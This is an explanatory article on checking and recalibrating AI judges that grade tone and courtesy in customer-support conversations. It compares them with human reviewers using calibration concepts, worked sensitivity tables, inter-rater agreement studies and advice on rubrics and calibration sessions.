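# Recalibrating Learned Verifiers Against Human Judgement of Tone and Courtesy

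## Why a verifier of tone has to be checked against people

A learned verifier is a model that judges a piece of work, such as a conversation between a customer and a support agent, and returns a verdict, a score or a ranking. The agent may be a person or another AI system.

Employers use learned verifiers because people are slow and expensive graders. Pannini and Benassi (2026) report in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that supervisors in British call centres used to listen to a sample of each agent's calls, and software can now analyse every one. Their survey of more than 700 workers found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, which typically includes sentiment analysis, software that rates the feeling in what people say. Union representatives said such scores can move the variable part of a worker's pay by up to 40%.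 Some workers could get no explanation when their scores dropped. *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, describes a system that assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and gives managers a pass or fail score. The Co-op replied that the tool supports staff and makes no decisions.

Anyone who relies on a verifier's verdicts needs to know how often they are wrong. A program can measure this for some parts of a support conversation, but not for tone. The only way to check verdicts on tone is to have people grade a sample of the same conversations and compare the results. People also disagree with one another about courtesy, which makes the comparison harder to interpret but no less necessary.

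### Kinds of learned verifier

A judge gives one output a verdict or a score. Most judges are now general-purpose language models given the conversation and written grading instructions, usually called a rubric. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, prompted five models in this way to grade simulated support conversations on six dimensions, including communication quality on a scale from 1 to 5. A prompted judge needs no training data, and a team can change its standard by editing the rubric.

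A team can also train a classifier to predict the labels that people have given to a set of conversations. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) makes the same distinction in mathematics, between verifiers fine-tuned to check whether an answer matches a reference and general models prompted to do the checking. Because the classifier's standard is stored in its weights, changing it generally requires new labels and more training.

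A ranker orders several outputs or picks the best of them. Given four draft replies to an angry customer, it might choose the most courteous. The ranking is only relative, so if all four replies are curt, the one it picks will be curt too.

Reward models return a number, and developers mostly use them to train other models. In a common method, people compare two outputs and choose the better one, and the reward model learns scores that reproduce their choices.

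These names describe how a verifier is used more than how it is built. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines both judges and reward models as functions that take a query and a response and return a number. In the paper's experiments, reward models return any value between 0 and 1, while judges return only 0 or 1. Applying a cut-off to a reward model's scores makes it a judge, and a judge whose scores are used to sort outputs is a ranker.

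Learned verifiers of every kind produce verdicts that are easy to obtain but fallible. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Checker*, surveyed roughly 150 verifiers for robots and grouped them by the source of the judgement: people, written rules, learned models, or signals inside the robot's own controller. Credibility fell as verdicts became easier to produce and more plentiful. Support desks seem to face much the same trade-off, though they are very different from robots. Human verdicts come closest to capturing what the task is about, but getting one for every conversation would be too expensive.

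### Refunds and courtesy

A deterministic oracle is a program that always returns the correct verdict, as the proof checker Lean does for formal mathematics. Some parts of customer support can also be checked this way. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes an illustrative test in which an AI agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. A program can check that the refund is no more than 100 and that the ticket's status is "resolved" by reading fields in a record. The test also covers whether the agent showed empathy for the customer's frustration, which a language model judges from the transcript using a rubric.

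*τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, takes programmatic grading about as far as it can go. Each task has exactly one correct final state of the company's database. When the conversation ends, a program gives 1 or 0 for whether the database matches that state and 1 or 0 for whether the agent's messages contained all the necessary information, then multiplies the two. *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for testing the graders of AI agents, fairly describes this as objective, programmatic measurement. But the score doesn't measure manners, so an agent that sneered at the customer throughout would still score 1 if it gave the necessary information and processed the right exchange.

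A program can count polite words without error, but the count doesn't measure whether a reply is courteous. Fortune (2026) reported that a headset system on trial at Burger King can track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you". However, "thank you for finally reading the instructions" is rude even though it contains "thank you", and a warm and patient reply may contain none of these words.

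Even for refunds, a program can reliably check only the condition somebody wrote into it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution. Still, a program can look up whether a refund exceeded 100, and the answer does not depend on who looks, whereas the database has no such field for courtesy.

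Results from Laskar and colleagues suggest how much simple rules can miss in a support conversation. Their rule-based checker verified that the agent had used every required tool, had recovered from any call to a tool outside its kit, and had brought the conversation to an end. One small model, Ministral-8B, passed 86.8% of the time under those rules and 10.8% on average across the five judges. For a conversation to pass, the judges' scores had to show a suitable outcome, good adherence to the company's procedure and its limits, and no invented actions. Communication quality did not count towards the pass, so rudeness does not explain the gap.

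All five judges ranked GPT-5.4 first among the 17 models, but one passed 33.8% of GPT-5.4's conversations and another passed 58.6%, using the same transcripts and rubric. The rule-based checker does not show which pass rate is more accurate, and a sixth judge would only add another estimate, so a person has to read the transcripts.

### Three meanings of "calibration"

People who work on verifiers use "calibration" to mean different things, and a verifier can be calibrated in one sense but badly miscalibrated in another.

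Calibrating a judge often means matching its verdicts to human ones. Anthropic, for example, advises teams to calibrate judges with human experts until the two sets of grades differ little. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) keeps the judge frozen and uses a mapping to convert its scores into the ratings that people would give. If a judge's 7 out of 10 usually goes with a human 5, the mapping turns 7 into 5.

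In statistics, calibration means that scores behave as probabilities. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, put it in plain terms: of all the cases that a judge scores at 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be correct. Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, write the condition as

Pr[g = 1 | w = p] = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where w is the score from the cheap verifier and g is the verdict of the strongest check available, such as a human inspection, with 1 for correct. This is worth having when a score decides what happens next, for instance which conversations go to a supervisor. It is also weaker than it sounds. Kiyani and colleagues point out that a verifier can satisfy the condition perfectly and carry no information about any single case. If 8% of a desk's conversations are discourteous, a judge that returns a probability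 of 0.08 for every one of them is perfectly calibrated and useless.

A judge can also rank conversations correctly but give them badly wrong probabilities. Suppose three conversations have true probabilities of discourtesy of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a judge scores them 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. Afrin and Shihab stress that a good ordering is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are usable, and that calibration is specific to a judge and a particular stream of cases. A judge may be calibrated on billing queries but not on cancellations. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) measures closeness to human ratings and probabilistic calibration separately.

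In contact centres, "calibration" refers to a meeting to make scoring consistent. *Call Calibration*, a US government guidance page last reviewed in 2012, recommends sessions of at least an hour on five or six recorded calls. Everyone scores each call on the same form, a facilitator asks them to explain their scores, and the group works through the differences. A new team might aim for overall scores within five points of each other and tighten the target later. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, now offers such sessions in its call-centre software, where several managers grade the same contact and can compare their answers with a designated expert's. These sessions don't require a learned verifier, but they matter when there is one, because it cannot match human verdicts that change depending on who is grading.

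Recalibrating a verifier of tone means changing its cut-off, score mapping, instructions or weights so that its verdicts again match those of human graders.

The organisation first writes a standard for what counts as discourteous. Reviewers grade a sample of conversations under that standard, and each conversation's reference label is one reviewer's verdict or several reviewers' verdicts combined. An analyst compares the verifier's verdicts with these labels. If agreement falls below a preset level, called the trigger threshold, the team repairs the verifier and tests it on labelled conversations not used in the repair. Sampling then continues as before. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) illustrates the comparison step with retail and telecom calls. Three trained annotators independently scored each conversation, using the same rubric definitions that the language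 models received.

### A support desk in numbers

Suppose a support desk handles 20,000 conversations a week, and a judge marks each one courteous or discourteous. All the numbers in this example are invented for easy arithmetic. If reviewers graded every conversation, each 1,000 would divide as follows.

| | Judge: discourteous | Judge: courteous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: discourteous | 60 | 20 | 80 |
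| Reviewers: courteous | 40 | 880 | 920 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of conversations with a "discourteous" reference label that the judge flags. Reviewers found 80 such conversations and the judge flagged 60 of them, so its sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of conversations with a "courteous" reference label that the judge passes. The judge passed 880 of 920, so its specificity is 95.7%.

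The judge makes more mistakes on courteous conversations, despite its higher percentage there, because they are so much more common. Over a week of 20,000 conversations, it wrongly flags 800 courteous ones and misses 400 discourteous ones. Calculating either figure requires comparing the judge's verdict with the reviewers' verdict on each conversation. The totals, 100 flags from the judge and 80 from reviewers, are fairly close, but they would be just as close if the judge had flagged entirely the wrong conversations.

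Readers of the literature should check which verdict each paper counts as positive. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the probability that a judge marks a correct response as correct, and specificity as the probability that it marks an incorrect one as incorrect. If "courteous" replaces "correct" in these definitions, the desk's judge has a sensitivity of 95.7% and a specificity of 75%, so the names of the two rates are swapped although the judge is the same.

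Suppose the judge changes without anyone at the desk knowing, perhaps because a supplier has updated the model behind it. The conversations are as courteous as before, and the reviewers still apply the same standard.

| | Judge: discourteous | Judge: courteous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers: discourteous | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Reviewers: courteous | 10 | 910 | 920 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

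Sensitivity has fallen to 50% and specificity has risen to 98.9%. The judge now misses 800 discourteous conversations a week, twice as many as before.

The desk's managers would see that the share of conversations flagged has halved, from 10% to 5%, which looks like a marked improvement in manners. Wrongful flags have dropped from 800 a week to 200, so fewer agents have cause to dispute their marks. Without a reviewer's help, the only bad news managers would get is complaints from customers, and many people who get a rude reply never complain.

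Anthropic suggests that once a grading system is robust, occasional human review is enough. That seems reasonable for a judge that doesn't change, but at this desk any damage would last until the next review.

If the number of flags halves, the judge may have changed, or a training course may have improved the agents' tone, and the flags alone cannot show which. Afrin and Shihab prove a general result of this kind for probability scores. Suppose a team has labelled cases from an old stream but only unlabelled cases and their scores from a new one. Without further assumptions about how the labels relate to what the team can observe, there are pairs of possible new streams that look identical to the team but have different correct labels, and any method it uses will have a calibration error of at least a quarter on one of the two. Rerunning the judge on old conversations that reviewers had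 already labelled would expose a change in the judge, though those labels also came from people. To detect a change in the conversations themselves, reviewers have to read some of the new ones.

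## How far people agree about politeness, courtesy and empathy

A judge that differs from one reviewer may agree with another, so an analyst needs to know how often reviewers disagree with each other. Researchers have measured agreement on online requests, office emails, customer-service tweets and conversations about personal troubles. Raters mostly agree about obvious rudeness, obvious warmth and visible acts such as an apology, but much less about borderline cases and what somebody felt.

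### Clear cases and borderline ones

The best evidence on borderline cases comes from the Stanford politeness corpus, a collection of nearly 11,000 requests described in *A computational approach to politeness with application to social factors* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues, 2013). The requests came from Wikipedia editors and users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Each was two sentences long and ended in a question. Five people rated each request by imagining that a co-worker had emailed it and moving a slider between "very impolite" and "very polite". All the raters lived in the United States. The researchers screened them with a paraphrasing task and removed anyone whose answers looked random.

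Some people use the ends of a slider more than others, so the researchers put each person's scores on a common scale before averaging the five scores for a request. They then sorted the requests by average score into four equal groups and counted how often all five raters had chosen the same side, polite or impolite.

| Requests, by average score | Wikipedia: all five agree | Stack Exchange: all five agree |
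|---|---|---|
| Least polite quarter | 62% | 37% |
| Second quarter | 8% | 4% |
| Third quarter | 3% | 6% |
| Most polite quarter | 51% | 46% |

The five raters were unanimous on roughly 31% of all the Wikipedia requests. In the middle half of the requests, they were unanimous about as often as five coin tosses would all match, which is about 6% of the time.

Part of the gap between the outer and middle groups follows from the method. The same five scores determine both a request's group and its measured agreement, and when raters disagree about a request, its average tends to fall near the middle. A second experiment avoids this problem by using three new ratings for each request. Among requests in the most polite and least polite quarters, the new average fell on the same side as the old one for 87% of those from Wikipedia and 81% of those from Stack Exchange. The two panels therefore sometimes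 disagreed even about requests that the first had found clearly polite or clearly impolite.

Reviewers at the support desk labelled 80 of every 1,000 conversations discourteous, but a second group would be unlikely to pick exactly the same 80. The two groups would probably disagree mostly about replies that were only a little curt.

### Who the raters are

Most of the other studies report agreement beyond chance. Two reviewers who passed every conversation without reading it would always agree, so a high percentage of agreement can mean very little. Kappa, a common correction, is 0 when raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Krippendorff's alpha uses the same principle and can handle many raters who each grade only some of the items.

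Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, collected politeness ratings from 506 people recruited to match the US population by sex, age and race. They rated 3,718 work emails from 1 to 5, imagining that a colleague had sent them. Some were original emails from the energy company Enron, and the rest were versions that other participants had rewritten to sound more polite. Agreement between raters (alpha) was 0.43, both in a pilot with eight raters and across all 25,042 ratings in the full study, so one person's score is a poor guide to another's. Averages were more dependable. The original emails averaged 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6, so raters as a group did notice the added politeness.

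The same project found an alpha of only 0.29 when 262 people rated how offensive Reddit comments were. The researchers deliberately chose mostly borderline comments, so the low agreement fits the pattern in the Stanford corpus.

Politeness scores also varied with raters' backgrounds. After controlling for the email and raters' other characteristics, Pei and Jurgens found that Black raters scored emails 0.19 points higher on average than Asian raters. Raters with a college degree gave scores about 0.15 points lower than those whose education ended at high school. Every older age group gave scores 0.08 to 0.31 points higher than raters aged 18 to 25, and women gave scores 0.04 points lower than men.

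Each of these shifts is less than half as large as the change that the rewriting produced. They probably explain only a small part of the disagreement, though they could change verdicts close to a cut-off. Pei and Jurgens regard such differences as valid views rather than mistakes. If the same tendencies hold in customer service, a team of reviewers who are all recent graduates may judge slightly more strictly than the customers would.

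Raters also tended to agree more about politeness in their own language than in English. For *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) gathered 500 Wikipedia requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean and Hungarian. Three bilingual raters scored each request from −3 to 3, and the raters also scored some requests in English. Agreement was the average correlation between pairs of raters, where 1 means that two people ranked the requests identically and 0 means that their rankings were unrelated. It was 0.46 in the raters' own languages and 0.36 in English. The gap was widest for Korean speakers, at 0.60 in Korean and 0.34 in English. Tamil speakers agreed less in their own language, at 0.33 in Tamil and 0.38 in English according to the paper's table, although Srinivasan and Choi write that agreement was higher in the native language for all nine groups.

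The gap may have other causes, since the English requests were different texts. The screening may also have made the raters more alike than most people are, because it removed anyone whose scores differed sharply from a politeness model's confident predictions. Still, a company whose reviewers grade conversations in a second language has some reason to expect less agreement, and a figure measured on its English desk may not hold for its Korean one.

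### What the raters judge

Raters can also disagree because they understand the question differently. In *Towards automatic identification of linguistic politeness in Hindi texts*, Kumar (2021) asked two people to classify 150 texts as neutral, appropriate, polite or impolite. "Appropriate" covered courtesies that people notice only when they are missing, such as the respectful pronoun for an older person, while "polite" meant more courtesy than the situation required. The raters agreed on only 50% of the texts.

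Kumar attributed this mainly to confusion about the four classes and gave the raters a more detailed manual. The raters then revised their labels and agreed on around 80%. The improvement is encouraging, but both figures are raw percentages, and the raters were correcting labels on texts they had already seen, which is an easier test than labelling new ones. Support desks have the same problem with definitions, since a correct but plain reply might count as courteous or only as not rude.

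Agreement about courtesy can be high in customer service. In *Courteously Yours* (Golchha, Firdaus and colleagues, 2019), three annotators sorted sentences from companies' Twitter replies to customers into purely courteous ones ("Sorry to hear about the trouble!"), purely informative ones and mixtures of the two. Kappa was about 0.80. The annotators saw the sentences without the surrounding conversation and with similar sentences grouped together, so much of the task was recognising stock phrases.

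Raters agreed almost as closely on whether a courtesy suits the conversation as on sorting sentences, although the judgement sounds much harder. Golchha and colleagues trained models to add courtesies to plain replies. For 500 sampled replies, three raters looked at the preceding conversation and marked the added courtesy as appropriate, absent or inappropriate, with a kappa of 0.77. They agreed less, at 0.67, about whether a reply had kept all the information in the plain version, which seems the more factual question.

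The material probably made appropriateness easier to judge, because these models' mistakes in courtesy could be obvious. One reply apologised for the inconvenience and then wished the customer's children an amazing Halloween. People who agree about errors like that may still disagree about subtler cases, such as whether a competent agent's third apology sounds sincere.

Oraby, Gundecha and colleagues (2017), in *How May I Help You?*, had five people read each of 800 Twitter customer-service conversations from four companies. The raters first labelled what each message did. Agreement (kappa) was 0.87 for apologies and thanks, but between 0.21 and 0.40 for sarcasm. The raters also answered three questions about each conversation as a whole.

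| Question about the conversation | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Did the customer seem satisfied by the end? | 0.62 |
| Had the company resolved the problem by the end? | 0.51 |
| Did the customer seem frustrated at any point? | 0.38 |

The question about frustration requires more judgement from the rater, who has to consider every message and decide how much annoyance is enough to count. Even these figures may overstate how much people agree, because the researchers worked in batches and dropped raters who had too often disagreed with the majority.

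A majority verdict can hide weak agreement, because a vote of three to two produces the same label as a unanimous one. Raters could answer that they couldn't tell, but if all five choose yes or no, there is always a majority. At least three of the five raters gave the same definite answer about frustration in 763 of the 800 conversations, compared with 716 for satisfaction, although kappa was much lower for frustration.

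Raters who agree about apologies and thanks may not agree about courtesy, because the effect of a polite word can depend on its position in a sentence. In the Stanford corpus, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues found that requests with "please" in the middle of a sentence scored well above average for politeness, while requests in which a sentence began with "Please" scored below average, presumably because the word often introduced an order.

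### Experts, crowdworkers and models

The fullest comparison of different kinds of rater concerns empathy. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, studied 200 text conversations, 50 from each of four collections, in which one person described a personal difficulty and another tried to offer support. Each collection had its own framework, a set of questions for grading the supporter's replies, and the four frameworks contained 21 questions in all.

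Three experts, all among the paper's authors, rated every conversation under its framework. Two were senior professors of communication, and the third had trained with one of them. The researchers compared the experts' ratings with those of language models and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. They tested three models, which gave similar results, and used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the main comparison.

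The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median over the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but its table of results supports 0.33.) Agreement varied widely from question to question.

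| What the rater judged | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Trying to explore the person's experiences and feelings ("Explorations") | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Dismissing the person's emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Using paraphrase to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
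| Communicating an understanding of the person's experiences and feelings ("Interpretations") | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |

Explorations and Interpretations belong to the same framework, and the experts rated both on the same 50 conversations with the same three-point scale, yet their kappa was 0.76 for Explorations and 0.29 for Interpretations. An attempt to explore somebody's feelings is usually a question, which a rater can point to in the text. To decide whether a reply communicates understanding, a rater has to guess what the supporter grasped and how the other person would take it. Kumar and colleagues similarly explain that experts agreed more when a rating question concerned clear wording or behaviour, and less when it required a judgement about intentions or emotional states, which a transcript does not show.

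The low figure for Interpretations came mostly from one expert. The other two agreed with each other at 0.62, while the third agreed with them at only 0.26 and 0.29. In a panel of three, one person with a different idea of what counts as understanding can pull the median down this far.

People do not always agree more about visible acts than about inferred states. Experts reached a kappa of 0.60 on whether a reply would make someone feel understood and 0.65 on whether it would make them feel validated. But their answers to the different questions in that framework overlapped heavily, so they may have been agreeing about a general impression of the reply. Their kappa for fluency was only 0.28, although fluency is visible in the text. This may be because nearly every reply was easy to read, since kappa tends to be low when ratings hardly vary.

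The medians of 0.60 and 0.58 do not show that the model was as reliable as an expert. The researchers compared the experts with one another individually, but compared the model with the median of the three experts' scores, which is steadier than any one expert's scores. This may be why agreement on Interpretations was 0.59 for the model but only 0.29 among the experts. The model's prompt also included three example conversations from each collection, with experts' scores.

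The study better supports a narrower conclusion, that the model tended to agree with the experts on the questions where the experts agreed with one another. Across the 21 questions, the kappas between experts and the kappas between the model and the experts had a correlation of 0.67. The model fell furthest short on the question closest to rudeness, which was whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.49, and the model agreed with them at only 0.17. The model dates from early 2025 and newer ones may do better, but good agreement about empathy in general does not establish that a judge can recognise discourtesy.

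Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In one conversation the supporter replied that everyone wishes things were different, which the experts considered dismissive. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought the remark validated the person's emotions, a third thought it encouraged them to say more, and a fourth thought it showed understanding. No expert read a reply as validating or understanding when another expert read it as dismissive.

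Even after up to an hour of training, with feedback on 100 practice ratings, the crowdworkers who rated Explorations reached an agreement of only 0.51 with the experts. The experts had only brief instructions, so their figures may understate how well people can agree. Communication researchers normally train raters together until they agree well enough, and Kumar and colleagues cite an alpha of 0.73 for trained raters who graded 15-minute conversations under another framework.

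Experts may still be poor judges of how a reply felt to the person who received it. In one of the four collections, the people who had described their troubles also rated the replies. On six of that framework's nine questions, the crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the recipients may both simply have rated generously, and 0.33 is still weak agreement. But customers and trained reviewers could differ in the same way, and a high kappa among reviewers would not reveal it.

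### High agreement in recent customer-service studies

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. It analyses a field experiment on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in which human workers supervised an AI agent and took over some of its chats. A language model graded the messages workers sent after taking over. For empathy, it gave 1 to a mechanical response, 2 to a general or templated one, and 3 to one that fitted the context.

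To check the model, two trained research assistants labelled 500 chats for each measure without seeing its grades. The human and model labels for empathy matched in 95% of chats, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa was 0.82 for the customer's negative sentiment, which was rated on a five-point scale.

The model's kappa of 0.88, compared with the experts' 0.58, does not show that the model agrees with people better than people agree with one another. The two research assistants discussed each disagreement until they settled on a single label, and Wang and colleagues compared the model with that consensus. They do not report how often the assistants had agreed before discussion, and this cannot be inferred from the kappa of 0.88.

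The assistants also used the same rubric and worked examples as the model. Wang and colleagues had refined these in several stages, adding rules, for example that a standard apology alone does not count as high empathy. They also told the model to give lower scores when a chat contained too little evidence. Such rules make raters score what they can find in the text rather than what the worker felt, much as Explorations does. High agreement therefore shows that the model and the assistants applied the rules in the same way. Customers, or reviewers with a different rubric, might disagree with both.

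The workers' use of templates may also have helped, since stock replies are probably easier to grade than free conversation. Wang and colleagues also ran the model ten times on the same chats and obtained kappas above 0.90, and a second model agreed with the first at above 0.80. These are useful checks of consistency, but repeated runs and different models can make the same mistakes.

Some of the remaining disagreements were close calls. One customer asked why "red envelopes", a type of promotion, would not work. Another asked why a payment function had worked for a first order but not for later ones. Human labellers scored the first customer 2 (slightly negative) and the second 1 (neutral). The model gave the opposite scores, and it is hard to tell from the messages alone which is right.

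*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, a benchmark of 2,500 simulated complaints in five industries, including airlines, hotels and retail. GPT-5 scores each finished conversation from 1 to 5 on how the agent treated the customer, how well it handled the process, and whether the outcome was appropriate. The AI agents consistently scored higher on outcomes than on treatment of the customer.

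Ng and colleagues compared the model's judgements with human ratings, and used three other models to test whether the ranking of the agents depended on the judge. Judges can agree on a ranking more easily than on a single conversation. Each agent's score is an average over many conversations, so two judges can differ on a large share of them and still put the agents in the same order. Laskar and colleagues' five judges, for example, agreed on the best model but not on its pass rate. A stable ranking helps a company choose between AI agents, but it is much weaker support for marking down one worker over one conversation.

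## Writing the standard and settling disagreement between reviewers

In the Taobao study, people and a model agreed closely about empathy after the researchers gave both the same detailed rules. A support desk needs similar rules, because reviewers asked only "Was the agent courteous?" must each decide what courtesy requires. Chrome for Developers' *Build an expert judge* describes two designers grading whether a design is "playful". If one looks for creative language and the other for bright colours, their conflicting labels will make any judge built on them unreliable.

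### Splitting courtesy into items

Suppose the desk writes three items, each about something a reviewer can point to in the conversation.

| Item | A reply that passes | A reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the problem | "I can see that we charged you twice." | "Send me your order number." |
| Does not blame the customer | "The password didn't match our records." | "You got your password wrong again." |
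| Apologises when the company is at fault | "I'm sorry, that was our mistake." | "The second payment will go back to your card." |

Each item needs further rules. Agents sometimes have to explain that a customer entered the wrong password, so the rule on blame should allow a plain statement of what happened but not criticism. The apology item applies only when the company is at fault, so reviewers need a "not applicable" answer and access to the order record. The judge needs the same record, or some of its disagreements with reviewers will come from missing information about fault rather than from tone.

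Reviewers need a definition even when they are only counting. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), three trained annotators counted the turns a voice agent took to recover from a speech-recognition error. For one set of 40 telecom conversations, their figures were 1.3, 2.0 and 4.9.

Splitting a quality into narrower questions does not by itself raise agreement between reviewers. Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed more closely on one broad question about empathy, with a median kappa of 0.53, than on a narrower question from another framework about whether a reply communicated understanding. Narrower questions help when they describe visible behaviour and differ from one another. If the answers largely overlap, as they did in two of the frameworks, the extra questions add work but little information.

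The desk also has to decide how the items combine. If failing any item means failing the conversation, small error rates on each item add up. Suppose a reviewer wrongly fails a courteous conversation on each of the three items 5% of the time, and the errors are independent. The chance of wrongly failing that conversation on at least one item is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Of the 920 courteous conversations in every 1,000, the reviewer would wrongly fail about 131, more than the 80 conversations that should fail.

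A reply can also meet every item and still sound cold. A customer might write for the third time about a duplicate charge and mention that it made her rent payment bounce. If the agent replies, "We charged you twice. We apologise for the error. The refund will take five working days," the reply passes all three items but ignores both the rent and the two earlier messages. The desk could add an item about responding to the consequences of a problem, though agents could soon learn a stock phrase that satisfies it. Conversely, "All fixed, Maria! The extra payment is already on its way back to you" would fail for lacking an apology, but few customers would object to it.

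For this reason the desk should also ask whether the agent was discourteous overall, and use that answer as the reference label. The items then help explain the verdict, and conversations that pass every item but fail overall show what the list is missing. An overall grade alone is hard to give consistently. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024) watched nine practitioners use a tool that asked for a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each output. Three struggled to keep all their criteria in mind at once and wanted to grade each one separately.

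### Pass/fail, scales and pairs

A pass/fail verdict is quick to give and matches the decision the desk's judge has to make, but it doesn't distinguish a slightly curt reply from a sneering one. Chrome for Developers recommends pass/fail labels with a written reason for each. The reasons preserve some of the lost detail and later help the team find out why the judge and the experts disagree.

A graded scale records how rude a reply was, but somebody has to choose the score at which a conversation fails, and that choice can greatly change the results. Kumar and colleagues compared crowdworkers' ratings with an expert's on a seven-point question about whether a reply would make someone feel accepted. They measured agreement using F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both false alarms and misses. F1 was 16.4 when the ratings had to match exactly. When the researchers reduced the scale to two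 categories, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7, depending on where they divided the scale. A desk that chooses the dividing point after seeing the results could make the same judge look poor or excellent.

In a pairwise comparison, reviewers choose the more courteous of two replies. They don't have to agree on where rudeness begins or be equally strict. The format works well for two drafts answering the same message, so it suits checking a ranker. It works less well for conversations with different customers and problems. Because the choices are relative, they can't show how many conversations were discourteous.

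### Who should review

Quality staff know the company's policies and can open the customer's account, so they can tell whether the agent owed an apology. But they may know the agents personally, and after years of reading complaints they may no longer notice a brusque reply.

Customers know how a reply felt and what happened to them before the conversation began. However, a customer who didn't get a refund may mark down a polite agent, and the customers who answer surveys may not be typical.

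Outside raters have no stake in the result, and a company can recruit people who resemble its customers. But they usually see only the transcript. Hiring more of them doesn't necessarily help, because averaging removes random differences between raters but not a leniency they share. When Kumar and colleagues averaged the crowdworkers' ratings, the average still agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another.

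Chrome for Developers says 30 good labels from an expert are "infinitely better" than 300 from non-experts. That makes sense for a brand's colours, since the designers set the standard. The advice is less convincing for courtesy, because on most questions Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers came closer than the experts to the ratings of people who had received the replies. The desk could have quality staff provide the reference labels and ask some customers or outside raters to grade some of the same conversations. If those customers or raters object to many replies that staff pass, the standard probably needs to change.

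According to Chrome for Developers, a judge built on one expert's labels will inherit that person's biases, two experts can reveal disagreements but not break ties, and three can produce a majority. A team with only one expert can ask that person to regrade a random 10% of the sample a week later, without seeing the earlier labels. If the two sets of labels differ, the standard is not yet stable.

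The same guidance suggests saving time by having a language model draft the labels for experts to correct. This is risky for reference labels, because reviewers who see a model's verdict first may lean towards accepting it, and the desk would then overestimate how well a similar judge agrees with people.

### Calibration sessions

Reviewers also need practice applying the standard, which contact centres provide through calibration sessions. *Call Calibration* advises sending out the recordings in advance and starting the discussion of each call with one person's summary, including the reason for each deduction. The facilitator then sends any decisions to all participants. Participants need not agree on the final score, provided they understand the criteria and apply them consistently afterwards. *Call Calibration* also warns teams not to settle a question just because everyone is tired of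 discussing it.

In a 2017 manual, CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, required the contractors that answer health-care providers' calls to hold monthly sessions. Contractors with several call centres had to include the reviewers from all of them. For its national sessions, CMS preferred calls that would prompt discussion over perfect ones, and welcomed examples of exceptional and unacceptable behaviour.

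Difficult calls are useful for finding vague rules, but reviewers will probably agree less about them than about ordinary calls. Scores also stop being independent once reviewers have discussed them. A desk that wants to measure agreement should therefore grade a random sample separately and save the scores reviewers gave before discussing them.

AWS's *Calibration sessions for performance evaluations* describes a report that the organiser can download after a session in Amazon's contact-centre software. The report gives each manager's deviation from the designated expert and the average deviation on each question. A manager who differs from the expert on most questions probably needs training, but if most managers differ from the expert on the same question, the question probably needs rewording. The expert is usually the quality manager running the session, so small deviations show only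 that reviewers can reproduce that manager's judgement, which customers may not share.

*Call Calibration* tells teams to discuss facts rather than feelings, and to warn anyone who grades by a personal standard. These rules work well for deciding whether an agent apologised, but less well for judging overall tone. A reviewer who finds a reply cold may have noticed something that customers would feel too, and a warning could discourage her from reporting it.

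### How the standard changes as people grade

Reviewers often discover what they mean by a standard only when they try to use it. Shankar and colleagues called this "criteria drift". Their nine participants had up to 40 minutes to build automatic checks, most of them for a model that picked out well-known people and organisations in tweets. Participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading.

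Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require this of only most names. One of these two also twice failed an output they didn't believe was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Another participant thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

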